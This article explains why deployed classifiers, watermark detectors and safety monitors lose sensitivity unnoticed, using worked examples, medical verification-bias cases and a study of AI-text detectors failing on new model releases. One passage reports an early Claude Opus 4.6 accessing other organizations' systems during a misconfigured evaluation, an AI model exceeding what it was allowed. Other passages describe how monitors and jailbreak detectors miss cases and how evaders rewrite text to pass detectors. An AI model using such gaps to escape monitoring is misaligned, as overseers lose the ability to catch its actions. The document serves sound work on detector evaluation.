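# Loss of detection sensitivity in deployed classifiers, watermarks and safety monitors

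## What does it mean for a deployed detector to lose sensitivity?

A detector flags items as belonging to some class of concern, such as spam, machine-written text or dangerous requests. Developers test it on labelled examples and then deploy it, and it may run for years on material that nobody has labelled. Whether the test results still hold a year later depends on how much the material has changed, and material that AI systems write, or help people write, changes quickly.

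The simplest kind of detector is a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to tell two classes apart. An email spam filter is one example. A watermark detector looks for a hidden statistical signal that a generator (a model that produces text, images, audio or video) has placed in its own output. A photo-sharing site might use one to check uploads for the mark an image generator leaves in the pixels. A safety monitor checks a running AI model's text, reasoning or internal activations and reports suspected problems. A company that lets an AI agent work on its code might use a monitor to catch commands that would delete files outside the project. The categories overlap, since many monitors contain a classifier, and some consist of a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations.

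### Scores, thresholds and errors

Nearly all of these systems work in two steps. The detector first gives each item a score, which is higher the more strongly the item resembles the class of concern or, for a watermark, the more of the hidden signal the detector finds. It then flags every item whose score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) describes a computer science conference that ran every submission to one of its 2026 tracks through a commercial AI-text detector. The organizers rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the track, without review because of the detector's flags.

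Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags. Machine learning papers usually call it recall or the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates, so operators often decide first how many false flags they will tolerate and then accept the resulting sensitivity. Prevalence is the share of all items that are true cases, and precision is the share of flags that are correct.

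Suppose a messaging service handles one million messages a week, 1,000 of them harmful, and its detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Each week the detector catches 950 harmful messages and misses 50. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only 950 of its 10,940 flags are correct, a precision of about 8.7%. Precision is low despite the high sensitivity because only one message in a thousand is harmful, so even a 1% false positive rate produces many more false flags than correct ones.

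### What AUC leaves out

Papers often report the AUC (also called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of any of these numbers. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

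One problem with the AUC is that it averages over thresholds that no operator would use. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a set of tutorials, notes that two classifiers with the same AUC can perform differently at the threshold of interest. Nakajima and Mizuno tested publicly released detectors on scientific abstracts that language models had rewritten. The best AUC for any pairing of detector and model was 0.898, but at a false positive rate of 1%, that same detector caught only 17.0% of the rewrites. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) fixes the detection rate instead and reports false flags in surveillance video. At the threshold that catches 90% of anomalous frames, the median across its evaluations was about 31,931 false flags an hour, out of 36,000 frames.

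The AUC's other problem matters more for drift: it depends only on the order of the scores, not their size, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out. If every score drops by the same amount, the AUC doesn't change, but fewer true cases reach the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless messages each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, spaced to give the messaging service's 95% sensitivity and 1% false positive rate. The AUC is then about 0.998. If both curves shift down by one unit, the AUC stays the same, but sensitivity falls to 74%.

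Something close to this happens in practice. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted a probe for compliance in a language model on one subject domain and applied it to another, for every ordered pair of 20 domains. The average AUC fell only slightly, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains, but the thresholds transferred less well. A threshold set for 5% false positives in one domain gave a median false positive rate of 7% in other domains and more than 26% in the worst twentieth of cases, and recall fell as low as 25%.

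*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), on laser-based object detection for vehicles, distinguishes shifted score values from weaker separation between the two groups. The difference matters because choosing a new threshold compensates for shifted values but cannot restore lost separation.

### Sensitivity as a quantity that changes over time

Write τ for the threshold. Sensitivity at time t is then

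S(t) = P(score ≥ τ, given a true case, at time t).

Sensitivity drift is a change in S(t), the underlying probability of detecting a true case, while the detector and τ stay the same. The measured weekly figure varies by chance even when S is constant. With 1,000 true cases a week and S at 95%, the share detected typically differs from 95% by about 0.7 percentage points.

A fixed detector's sensitivity can change because the words "given a true case, at time t" refer to a population, and the population can change. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* objects that the usual medical definition of sensitivity, the proportion of people with a disease who test positive, never specifies which people. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a hypothetical test for bacterial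 infection. Its sensitivity is 97% when researchers compare hospital patients with controls from another clinic, but 72% in the general population, where more of the infected people are close to the borderline. A pregnancy test would likewise have higher sensitivity in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some of the pregnant women are only days along.

For detectors it is useful to sort the true cases into types, such as scams, threats and instructions for weapons, or text from one generator and text from another. Let wₖ(t) be the share of true cases that belong to type k at time t, so that the shares add up to 1, and let sₖ(t) be the detector's sensitivity on that type. Then

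S(t) = Σₖ wₖ(t) · sₖ(t).

A detector's overall sensitivity is the average of its sensitivities to each type of positive case, weighted by how common each type is. It can fall because types that the detector catches poorly become more common, or because the detector catches a smaller share of some type than it used to.

Suppose a new type of harmful message appears on the messaging service, and the detector catches only 30% of these messages. The new type grows from zero to 54% of harmful messages, whose total stays at 1,000 a week.

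| | Harmful messages per week | Caught | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: known types | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| After: known types | 460 | 437 | 95% |
| After: new type | 540 | 162 | 30% |
| After: all types | 1,000 | 599 | 60% |

Sensitivity has fallen from 95% to 60%, and the number of missed messages has risen from 50 to 401. Nobody changed the detector, and it still catches the known types as well as it did at release. No error message appears, because nobody sees the missed messages. If the new type's share grows gradually, sensitivity also falls gradually. Each ten-percentage-point increase in that share lowers sensitivity by 6.5 points, so at a share of 10% sensitivity is still 88.5%.

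The AUC would show a much smaller decline. If we use the same bell curves as before and position the new type's curve so that 30% of it reaches the threshold, the AUC falls from about 0.998 to about 0.94.

The assumed gap between types, 95% against 30%, is plausible. Nakajima and Mizuno tested one version of Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, on abstracts rewritten by language models. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites from one model and 79.8% of those from another.

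To divide a fall between its two sources, compare a starting time 0 with a later time t:

S(t) − S(0) = Σₖ [wₖ(t) − wₖ(0)] · sₖ(0) + Σₖ wₖ(t) · [sₖ(t) − sₖ(0)].

The first sum measures the change due to the mix, and the second measures the change within types. For a type that did not exist at the start, sₖ(0) is the sensitivity the detector would have had on it. In the example, the first sum is 0.54 × (0.30 − 0.95), or about −35 points, and the second is zero. The loss would appear in the second sum if, say, scammers' customers moved to another language and the scammers translated the same scams into it, so that the detector caught 60% of them instead of 95%.

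The split depends on how finely the types are drawn. If scams in the new language count as a separate type, the same fall becomes a change of mix. If every distinct message is its own type, a detector that always gives the same message the same score has an sₖ of either 0 or 1, and all drift is change of mix. The decomposition is only as informative as the list of types, which can include only types that somebody has noticed. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses this kind of breakdown for detectors of jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safety training). It computes sensitivity separately for each family of attack, and treats changes in the AUC as a different effect from changes in coverage at the chosen threshold.

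### Which distribution shifts can change sensitivity

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was built or tested on and the data it now classifies. The literature classifies shifts by which probabilities change. Let X be all the features of an item that are available to the detector, and Y the item's true class. Since the detector is a fixed function of X, its sensitivity depends only on the distribution of X among true cases, P(X | Y = true case). A shift that does not change this distribution cannot change sensitivity.

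Label shift, also called prior probability shift, is a change in how common the classes are while the items within each class look the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate it with diseases and symptoms. More patients have flu in a flu season, but flu produces the same symptoms, so a test for flu catches the same share of cases. On the messaging service, if harmful messages double to 2,000 with the same mix of types, the detector catches 1,900 of them. Sensitivity is still 95%, and precision rises to about 16%.

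Pure label shift requires the classes themselves to stay unchanged, which González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, acknowledge is hard to meet or verify in practice. In simulations by Usher-Smith and colleagues, lowering the prevalence of a disease also lowered sensitivity, because a larger share of cases were borderline when the disease was rarer. A change in prevalence is therefore a reason to recheck sensitivity, even though prevalence is not part of its definition.

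Covariate shift is a change in the features while the relation between features and class stays the same. González and colleagues use the example of Twitter, which in 2017 raised the maximum length of a tweet from 140 to 280 characters. Longer tweets became more common, but what makes a tweet positive or negative did not change. A detector of abusive posts built on the short format could well lose sensitivity after such a change if a few abusive words now sit among many ordinary ones, though it could also gain sensitivity. If only the harmless items change, sensitivity stays the same and the false positive rate changes. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) give an example of this in *Hitting a Moving Target*. A method for estimating the share of AI text, trained on scientific abstracts from 2010, attributed 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020 to language models, when the true share must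 have been close to zero.

Concept drift, or concept shift, is a change in the relation between features and class, so that the same item should now get a different label. Suppose the messaging service widens its rule on harassment, and 250 messages a week that it used to allow now count as harmful. The detector was trained on the old rule and flags 25 of them. It now catches 975 of 1,250 harmful messages, a sensitivity of 78%, although the messages themselves have not changed. González and colleagues consider this the hardest kind of shift to handle, because no amount of unlabelled data can show that the rule has changed.

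The growth of a new type of harmful message does not fit neatly under any of these headings. One group has become more common, as in label shift, but the detector works with two classes, and the distribution of features within the harmful class has changed, so the guarantee for label shift does not apply. González and colleagues call this pattern local covariate shift, and observe that it would reduce to label shift if each hidden subclass had its own label. Other papers define the categories differently. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), for example, counts a uniform displacement of all the data as a possible cause of concept shift. Whether the true cases still look the way they did matters more for sensitivity than what the shift is called.

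### Losses that are not drift

Some detectors perform worse than their test results as soon as they are deployed. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained probes to recognize malicious prompts on 18 public datasets. The AUC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, where test prompts come from the same datasets as training prompts, but 0.912 when a whole dataset was held out at a time. This was partly because several datasets were entirely malicious and others entirely benign, so a probe could score well by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. The reported AUC and accuracy figures do not translate directly into lost sensitivity, but they show how a published result can already be too high at launch. If a vendor advertises 95% sensitivity but the true figure is 85% at launch and 80% a year later, the original test accounts for ten points of the shortfall and drift for five.

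Changes to the detector itself are separate from drift. Operators raise thresholds to reduce false flags, and vendors replace models. On September 30, 2026, shortly after Nakajima and Mizuno finished their queries, Pangram retired the version they had tested, so their miss rates may not hold for its successor. A record of sensitivity that identifies a detector only by product name will mix the effects of updates with drift. Probes are a less clear case, because an update to the monitored model changes the activations that the probe reads but not the probe itself. Under the definition above, a resulting fall in sensitivity counts as drift.

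Deliberate evasion also lowers S(t), and the formula does not distinguish it from other causes. Ren and colleagues separate evasion, in which people rewrite AI text until a particular detector passes it, from natural shifts, such as the release of new language models and slow changes in how humans write. Natural shifts happen whether or not a detector exists, but evaders respond to the detector and can do so again after every repair.

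## Why can sensitivity fall without anyone noticing?

An operator who wants to know whether a detector still works will often look first at how many items it flags, since the system can count those automatically. But the count depends on more than sensitivity. Write π for prevalence, S for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate. True cases make up a share π of all items, and the detector flags a share S of them. Harmless items make up the remaining 1 − π, and the detector flags a share f of those. The flag rate R, the share of all items that get flagged, is therefore

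R = πS + (1 − π)f.

The operator can observe R, but all three quantities on the right are unknown once the detector is in service, and many combinations of them give the same R.

On the messaging service, the spread of the new type of harmful message lowers the weekly flag count by about 3%, from 10,940 to 10,589, while misses rise from 50 to 401. The count would have fallen by almost the same amount if the detector's sensitivity had not changed and harmful messages had dropped from 1,000 a week to 630. If the false positive rate had also risen from 1% to 1.035% as the new type spread, the count would have stayed almost the same.

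| | Harmful messages | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 10,940 | 950 | 8.7% | 50 |
| Weaker detector | 1,000 | 60% | 1% | 10,589 | 599 | 5.7% | 401 |
| Fewer harmful messages | 630 | 95% | 1% | 10,592 | 599 | 5.7% | 31 |
| Weaker detector, more false flags | 1,000 | 60% | 1.035% | 10,939 | 599 | 5.5% | 401 |

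The flag count falls only slightly because so few of the original flags were correct. If only sensitivity changes, the relative fall in the flag count equals the original precision multiplied by the relative fall in sensitivity. Here precision was 8.7% and sensitivity fell by 37%, so the flag count falls by 3.2%. Even a detector that stopped catching any harmful messages would lose only 8.7% of its flags.

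Precision this low is common when true cases are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, puts precision at about 16% for the best tools and about 4% for GPT-5.1 when 2% of entries are bad. If GPT-5.1 lost half its sensitivity, its flag count would drop by about 2%.

Someone might still notice a sudden fall of 351 flags, because chance alone would typically move the weekly count by only about 100 if messages were independent of one another. But the new type might take a year to spread, in which case each week's count would be about seven flags lower than the last. Real traffic also varies with holidays, news and the number of users.

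When a detector has very few false positives, f is close to zero and R is roughly πS, so a 37% fall in sensitivity produces a 37% fall in flags. That drop is hard to overlook, but the photo-sharing site that checks uploads for a watermark could not tell from the count whether users were uploading fewer watermarked images or the detector was missing more of them.

### What reviewers can measure

Many operators have people check the flags. On the messaging service, reviewers who check every flag would see precision fall from 8.7% to 5.7% and the number of confirmed harmful messages fall from 950 to 599. They would know that something had changed, but they couldn't tell from these figures whether sensitivity had fallen or harmful messages had become rarer.

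Reviewing the flagged messages separates R into its two terms, πS for true positives and (1 − π)f for false positives. Because π is small, the second term gives a good estimate of f. The first term is the product of prevalence and sensitivity, so review can't determine either one separately. The 599 confirmed messages could be about 95% of 630, 60% of 1,000 or 6% of 10,000. An operator who trusts the sensitivity measured at release will assume the first and conclude that the service has become safer.

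Medical statisticians call the underlying problem verification bias. It arises when a test's result affects who gets the definitive examination that would show whether the test was right. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer screening. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose level of prostate-specific antigen exceeds a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so little is known about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

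In a classic 1983 paper, Begg and Greenes showed that leaving out unverified cases can seriously bias estimates of sensitivity, and that any correction needs an assumption about how cases were selected for verification. Their correction takes the disease rate among verified patients with negative results and applies it to all patients with negative results. It needs some verified negatives, so it can't be used if reviewers check only flagged cases. The simulation study that uses the prostate example found such corrections inadequate even with verified negatives when few of those negatives turn out to be misses.

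Sensitivity calculated only from reviewed messages can be much too high. If reviewers check only flagged messages, every harmful message they know about is one the detector caught, so the calculated sensitivity is 100% by construction. Suppose they also check a random one in every hundred unflagged messages. They will find about four of the 401 misses, and the calculated sensitivity will be 599 out of 603, or 99%. Audit sampling corrects this by counting each of those four misses a hundred times, which brings the estimate back to the true 60%.

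*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) points out that the accuracy measures medical researchers use for tests also apply to machine learning models. Partial verification bias applies to them too. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) studied algorithms that search electronic health records for patients with a given outcome. In 162 simulated scenarios, reviewers checked every flagged patient and a sample of the rest. Treating the reviewed patients as the whole cohort overstated sensitivity by 0.129 on average. Precision was exact because every flagged patient had been checked.

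Tang and colleagues also had complete chart reviews for a real group of breast cancer patients, so they knew what the algorithm had missed. Of 2,503 patients, 108 had a recurrence within three years. The algorithm's sensitivity was 63% and its precision 50%, so it flagged about 136 patients, 68 of them correctly, and missed 40 recurrences. A reviewer who checked only the flagged charts would have found the 68 false flags but none of the 40 missed recurrences.

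Even the precision figure depends on how reviewers choose their cases. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that precision stays unbiased if patients are chosen for verification by their test result alone, but not if other information about them affects the choice. If moderators start with flagged messages that a recipient has also reported, they will probably find a higher share of correct flags than in a random sample of flagged messages.

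### Complaints, late labels and old test sets

People harmed by a false flag usually have a reason to complain. A sender whose message is wrongly blocked will often notice and may demand to know why. When a harmful message is missed, there may be nobody who both knows about it and wants to report it. The recipient of a scam may not recognize it as one, and two people exchanging instructions for a weapon are unlikely to report each other.

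Suppose, generously, that 5% of errors of either kind lead someone to contact the messaging service. Before the new type spreads, the service gets about 500 complaints a week about false flags and two or three reports of missed messages. Afterwards it gets the same 500 complaints and about 20 reports. If the service counts the two separately, the rise in reports is a useful warning, provided people are as willing to report as before. The combined total rises by less than 4%. The complaints about false flags also give the operator a reason to raise the threshold, which would lower sensitivity further.

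A drop in sensitivity can go unnoticed because the true labels that would reveal it often arrive late or never. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, argues that without true labels, which rarely arrive in real time, a safety classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% produces no error signal. Periodic offline evaluation may then find the problem only after days or weeks, a delay Leong infers from how such systems work rather than measures. The detector's own output cannot reliably replace labels, because a classifier can be highly confident in wrong verdicts and software may record a monitor's empty response as an ordinary score.

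The delay can also run to months. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, accessed other organizations' systems during a security evaluation that was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic did not discover this until August, when a scan of 481 million transcripts found it and three similar incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A misconfigured evaluation caused the incident, and no detector had lost sensitivity, but it shows how long a true case can sit in stored records before anyone labels it.

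Rerunning the original test set doesn't help much either. A fixed detector that always gives the same item the same score will catch the same 95% of the old examples every time. The messaging service's test set contains none of the new type, so measured sensitivity would still be 95% a year after release, when true sensitivity is 60%. Rerunning the test can reveal a broken installation or an update that made the detector worse. It can also reveal changes in a probe's performance, but only if the operator runs the stored prompts through the current version of the monitored model rather than reusing activations saved at release.

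### Retraining a detector on its own flags

Whether regular retraining protects sensitivity depends on where the labels come from. The easiest source is the people who already review flags. In a week, the messaging service's reviewers confirm 162 of the 540 messages of the new type and never see the other 378.

If the training data treat every unflagged message as harmless, those 378 messages are mislabelled, and they outnumber the correctly labelled ones by more than two to one. The retrained detector could then catch less of the new type than the old one did. Leaving unflagged messages out of the training data avoids the wrong labels, but the new detector then learns to tell harmful from harmless only among messages the old one flagged, with no examples of what the old one missed. Once deployed, the new detector determines which messages reviewers see, so the gap can persist through repeated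 retraining.

Selective labels are labels that exist only where an earlier decision produced them. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show that a model trained on such labels can do worse than guessing on cases without them. They fine-tuned three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from emergency patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The models predicted which of these patients would have a stent or bypass within ten days, with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, their AUCs for predicting major cardiac events over the next 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

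Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to doctors' reasons for testing. Some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG, and doctors send patients with normal-looking ECGs for catheterization mainly when something else worries them, such as the patients' symptoms. If 5% of patients with normal-looking ECGs had such disease, and doctors tested 80% of those with the disease but only 10% of those without it, then about 30% of the tested patients would have it, compared with 1.2% of the untested. A model trained only on the tested patients may learn that a normal ECG is a sign of danger.

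Performance depended on the type of disease used for training, which fits this explanation. Schubert and colleagues used a second dataset to train models on kinds of heart attack that show up on an ECG, and these reached AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 among the untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur without ECG changes, had an AUC of 0.310. They acknowledge that the outcome for untested patients was an imperfect stand-in, because a missed case does not always lead to a major event and some events have other causes.

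The doctors' case only partly resembles that of a detector retrained on its own flags. The doctors knew things the model did not, whereas a detector chooses what to flag using only the item itself. Its flags leave whole regions of the data unlabeled, but they don't by themselves reverse the relationship between features and harm. User reports could reverse it. If reviewers see innocent-looking messages only when a recipient reports them, most of the innocent-looking messages in the training data may be harmful, and the detector may learn to treat innocent wording as suspicious.

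### A loss that took at least four years to find

One of the better-documented cases comes from medical testing. In late 2006, researchers in Sweden discovered a variant of *Chlamydia trachomatis*, the bacterium that causes chlamydia, that two widely used laboratory tests could not detect. Both tests looked for a particular stretch of DNA, and the variant lacked 377 base pairs of it (Herrmann, Törner and colleagues, 2008, *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*).

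*Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test* cites an estimate that the variant emerged between 2000 and 2002, which means it went unnoticed for roughly four to six years. When it was discovered, it accounted for up to 64% of chlamydia cases in some areas. Nobody was trying to evade the tests, but people with false negative results went untreated and infected others, which helped the variant spread faster than the strains the tests could detect.

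Chlamydia cases in Halland, a county on Sweden's west coast, fell unexpectedly by 25%. This could have meant that fewer people were infected. *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* describes how two researchers, Ripa and Nilsson, checked by running a second test, aimed at a different gene, alongside their routine one. They found that 13% of the samples were positive only on the second test. They could not have learned this from the routine test alone, however many of its positives they had confirmed.

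National case counts would have been a poor guide to the loss of sensitivity. According to *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis*, reported cases in Sweden rose from 13,905 in 1997 to 32,555 in 2006, partly because of changes in sexual behaviour, even though two of the common tests missed the variant for several of those years. In 2007, after laboratories had changed their methods, the count jumped to 47,099. Researchers interpreted the jump as a catch-up effect, though part of it may reflect a real increase, since cases kept rising afterwards.

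The closest AI case with comparable dates involved a configuration error, not drift. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not cover the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so there were no recorded flags to review. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap on August 14, 2026.

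To find out what it had missed, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search the messages people had sent during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Claude Sonnet 5 could also have missed high-risk transcripts, and reading the ones it flagged could not show how many.

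## What happens to detectors of AI-generated content when new generators are released?

Companies release new generators every few months, and each one produces a type of content that detectors should flag but that may be new to them. A detector's sensitivity to that content is unknown until someone measures it.

For text, the most detailed measurements come from Nakajima and Mizuno, who studied 23 language model versions released between June 2023 and August 2026: 14 from OpenAI, five from Alibaba and four from Meta. They took 4,000 abstracts that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published between 2009 and 2018, well before ChatGPT, and had every version rewrite every abstract. The model reduced the abstract to a list of key points, then wrote a new abstract from the list.

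The detectors were versions of RoBERTa-base, a small language model by current standards, fine-tuned on pairs of human abstracts and rewrites. Each detector's threshold was set at the score that only 1% of a separate set of human abstracts reached, and its sensitivity was measured on papers it had not seen. The detectors had an advantage that a commercial product would not have, because their training and test texts were of the same kind and came from the same journal.

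### Most releases do little harm, and a few do a great deal

The experiment compares four ways of maintaining a detector. Most operators are in the "past versions only" scenario just after a release, when people are already using the new model but nobody has yet collected training data from it.

| Scenario | Rewrites used for training | Sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | The version under test | Median 99.9% |
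| Past and current versions | The version under test and the same company's earlier ones | Median 99.3% |
| Past versions only | The same company's earlier versions | At least 85.5% for 18 of 20 versions, 26.6% for GPT-5, 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
| Frozen | The company's earliest version in the study | Frozen at GPT-4: at most 0.6% for GPT-5 and later versions. Frozen at Qwen2.5: 86% for Qwen3.8 |

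Detectors trained only on past versions did well at most releases, with a median of 95.4% across the 18 versions. But they failed almost completely on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and on Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released a year later as the first open-weight model of its Muse family. Large technical changes did not always make detectors fail. Meta redesigned its model architecture for Llama 4, but detectors trained on older Llama models still caught 99.2% of the rewrites.

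The older detectors failed on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer because they relied on features that the new models' text did not have. That text can still be distinguished from human writing, since detectors trained on the two models' rewrites caught 100.0% of GPT-5's and 97.4% of Muse-Glimmer's.

When Nakajima and Mizuno lowered the threshold to allow a false positive rate of 5% instead of 1%, detectors trained on past versions still caught only 57.9% of the GPT-5 rewrites and 14.0% of those from Muse-Glimmer. Most of the loss therefore comes from the detectors separating human and AI text less well, not from a downward shift in the scores.

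The detector fails on the new model's text from the day of release, but a journal's overall sensitivity would decline gradually as authors adopted the model, as on the messaging service. With a sensitivity of 95.4% for the models the detector covers and 3.8% for the new one, overall sensitivity would be about 77% once the new model accounted for a fifth of rewritten submissions, and just under 50% once it accounted for half.

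The time since a detector passed its tests is a poor guide to whether it still works. It may be fine after a year if no generator release since then has changed much, but it may also be failing within a month. Nakajima and Mizuno recommend rechecking detectors with every release instead of after a fixed period.

*EvoBench*, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, also tests detectors on successive versions within a model family, and Nakajima and Mizuno cite it as evidence that detectors lose accuracy between versions. Yu and colleagues trained the supervised detectors once, on the earliest version of each family, as in the frozen scenario above. Their results therefore can't show how a detector does if its owner retrains it at each release, which is closer to what a commercial vendor would do. Results for frozen detectors also depend heavily on the family. In the PNAS experiment,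 the detector frozen at GPT-4 was useless from GPT-5 onwards, but the one frozen at Qwen2.5 lost little in almost two years.

### Differences in vocabulary

Detectors often miss text from model versions they weren't trained on, whether those versions are newer or older. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector on each version and tested it on all the others. Among 104 pairs of versions from the same company, the detector trained on the earlier version caught fewer than half of the later version's rewrites in 47 pairs, and the detector trained on the later version caught fewer than half of the earlier version's rewrites in 41. Detectors trained on the three GPT-5.6 models, from June 2026, caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. These failures on older text suggest that detectors don't miss newer models' text simply because newer models write better.

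Text from old models stays in circulation, so a detector could lose sensitivity to material it used to catch if its vendor replaces old training data with new.

But models released at about the same time often resembled each other, even when they came from different companies. A detector trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites from Meta's Llama 3.3, which came out within a few weeks of it.

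To find out why detection carried over between some versions and not others, Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each version used each word. Let P and Q be the word frequencies of two versions, and let M be their average, ½(P + Q). The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the versions is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where D(P‖M) = Σ P(w) · log₂[P(w) / M(w)],

with the sum running over all words w. The quantity D, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of frequencies departs from another. The JSD is 0 if both versions use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. Suppose the whole vocabulary consisted of "crucial" and "key", and one version used "crucial" three times out of four while the other used it once out of four. M would be one half for each word, and the JSD would be about 0.19.

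Detection carried over less well between versions whose vocabularies differed more. Across all 253 pairs, the rank correlation between the JSD and the average sensitivity in the two directions was −0.85. It was still −0.80 after adjustment for the gap between release dates, the companies involved and the length of the rewrites. Detection collapsed at GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions furthest in vocabulary from any predecessor by the same company.

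A much simpler detector, which looks only at which words occur in each sentence, failed on the same two models. Trained on past versions, it caught 4.4% of the GPT-5 rewrites and 1.8% of those from Muse-Glimmer. The collapse is therefore not specific to one neural network. Nakajima and Mizuno acknowledge that these results don't prove that vocabulary causes the failures, since models that choose different words may also differ in other ways, such as sentence structure.

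They suggest using the JSD as an early warning because it requires only a sample of rewrites from the new model. But an operator with that sample can run the detector on it and count the misses. The JSD seems more useful as an explanation, or for choosing which releases to test thoroughly when the detector charges by the word.

### Screening for every version at once

An institution might try to avoid the problem by keeping examples from every model. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated two ways of doing this.

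In the union screen, the institution runs all 23 specialized detectors and flags an abstract if any of them does. This caught at least 98.6% of the rewrites from every version, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts because each detector adds false flags. If those false flags had been independent, the screen would have flagged about 21% of human abstracts, so they overlapped a good deal.

In the pooled screen, the institution trains a single detector on rewrites from all 23 versions. The detector flagged 0.8% of human abstracts and missed a median of 2.8% of rewrites, but it missed 33.8% of those from Muse-Glimmer, even though its training data included Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

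Part of the contrast comes from comparing the screens at different false positive rates. When Nakajima and Mizuno set one threshold for the union as a whole, it flagged 1.1% of human abstracts and caught a median of 99.3% of rewrites, somewhat better than the pooled detector. The union still missed 16.4% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

| Screen covering all 23 versions | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
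|---|---|---|
| Union, one threshold per detector | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| Union, one threshold for the whole screen | 1.1% | 16.4% |
| Pooled detector | 0.8% | 33.8% |

Both screens cover Muse-Glimmer, which an institution could not have done on the day Meta released it. With only the other 22 versions covered, the union (one threshold per detector) would have missed 17.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, and the pooled detector would have missed 57.5%. The detector trained only on Meta's earlier models missed 96.2%, so adding text from other companies' models helped. It did not help with GPT-5. A detector trained on all 11 earlier versions from the three companies caught 26.7% of the GPT-5 rewrites, practically the same as one trained only on OpenAI's earlier versions.

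Giving the pooled detector more data made it less reliable. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 230 pooled detectors on all the available rewrites instead of one rewrite per paper, and left the other training settings unchanged. In 22 of these detectors, median sensitivity to the versions in their training data fell below 50%. Those 22 flagged 1.16% of human-written abstracts, compared with 1.14% for the working detectors, so an operator who checked only the false positive rate would have had no reason to suspect them.

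### A commercial detector on the same abstracts

Commercial detectors train on more varied material than PNAS abstracts, so they may be better at detecting text from a new release. Nakajima and Mizuno tested one, Pangram 3.3.2, which was on sale until September 30, 2026, on 400 rewrites per model version and 5,000 human abstracts. It wrongly flagged one human abstract and missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewrites, depending on the model.

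Pangram performed worst on Muse-Glimmer, which came out about three months after this version of Pangram. It performed best on GPT-5, one of the two models on which the experimental detectors had failed. Pangram's developers had nine months to collect GPT-5 text, which may explain the difference.

Overall, though, a model's miss rate was not significantly correlated with its release date (rank correlation 0.25). With only 23 versions, a correlation would need to reach roughly 0.41 to be significant by the usual test, so a moderate trend could have gone undetected, but a strong one is unlikely.

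Miss rates also differed by discipline. Nakajima and Mizuno found the highest rate for abstracts in the health sciences (45.2%) and the lowest for those in the social sciences (26.5%), with the life sciences (33.4%) and the physical sciences (31.4%) in between. The average for all versions together, weighted by the number of papers in each discipline, is about 32%, and leaving out Muse-Glimmer only lowers it to about 30%. Most of Pangram's misses in this test therefore involved models older than the detector or about the same age. Drift can't account for all of them, and something about the rewrites themselves makes them hard for Pangram to detect even when it is familiar with the model.

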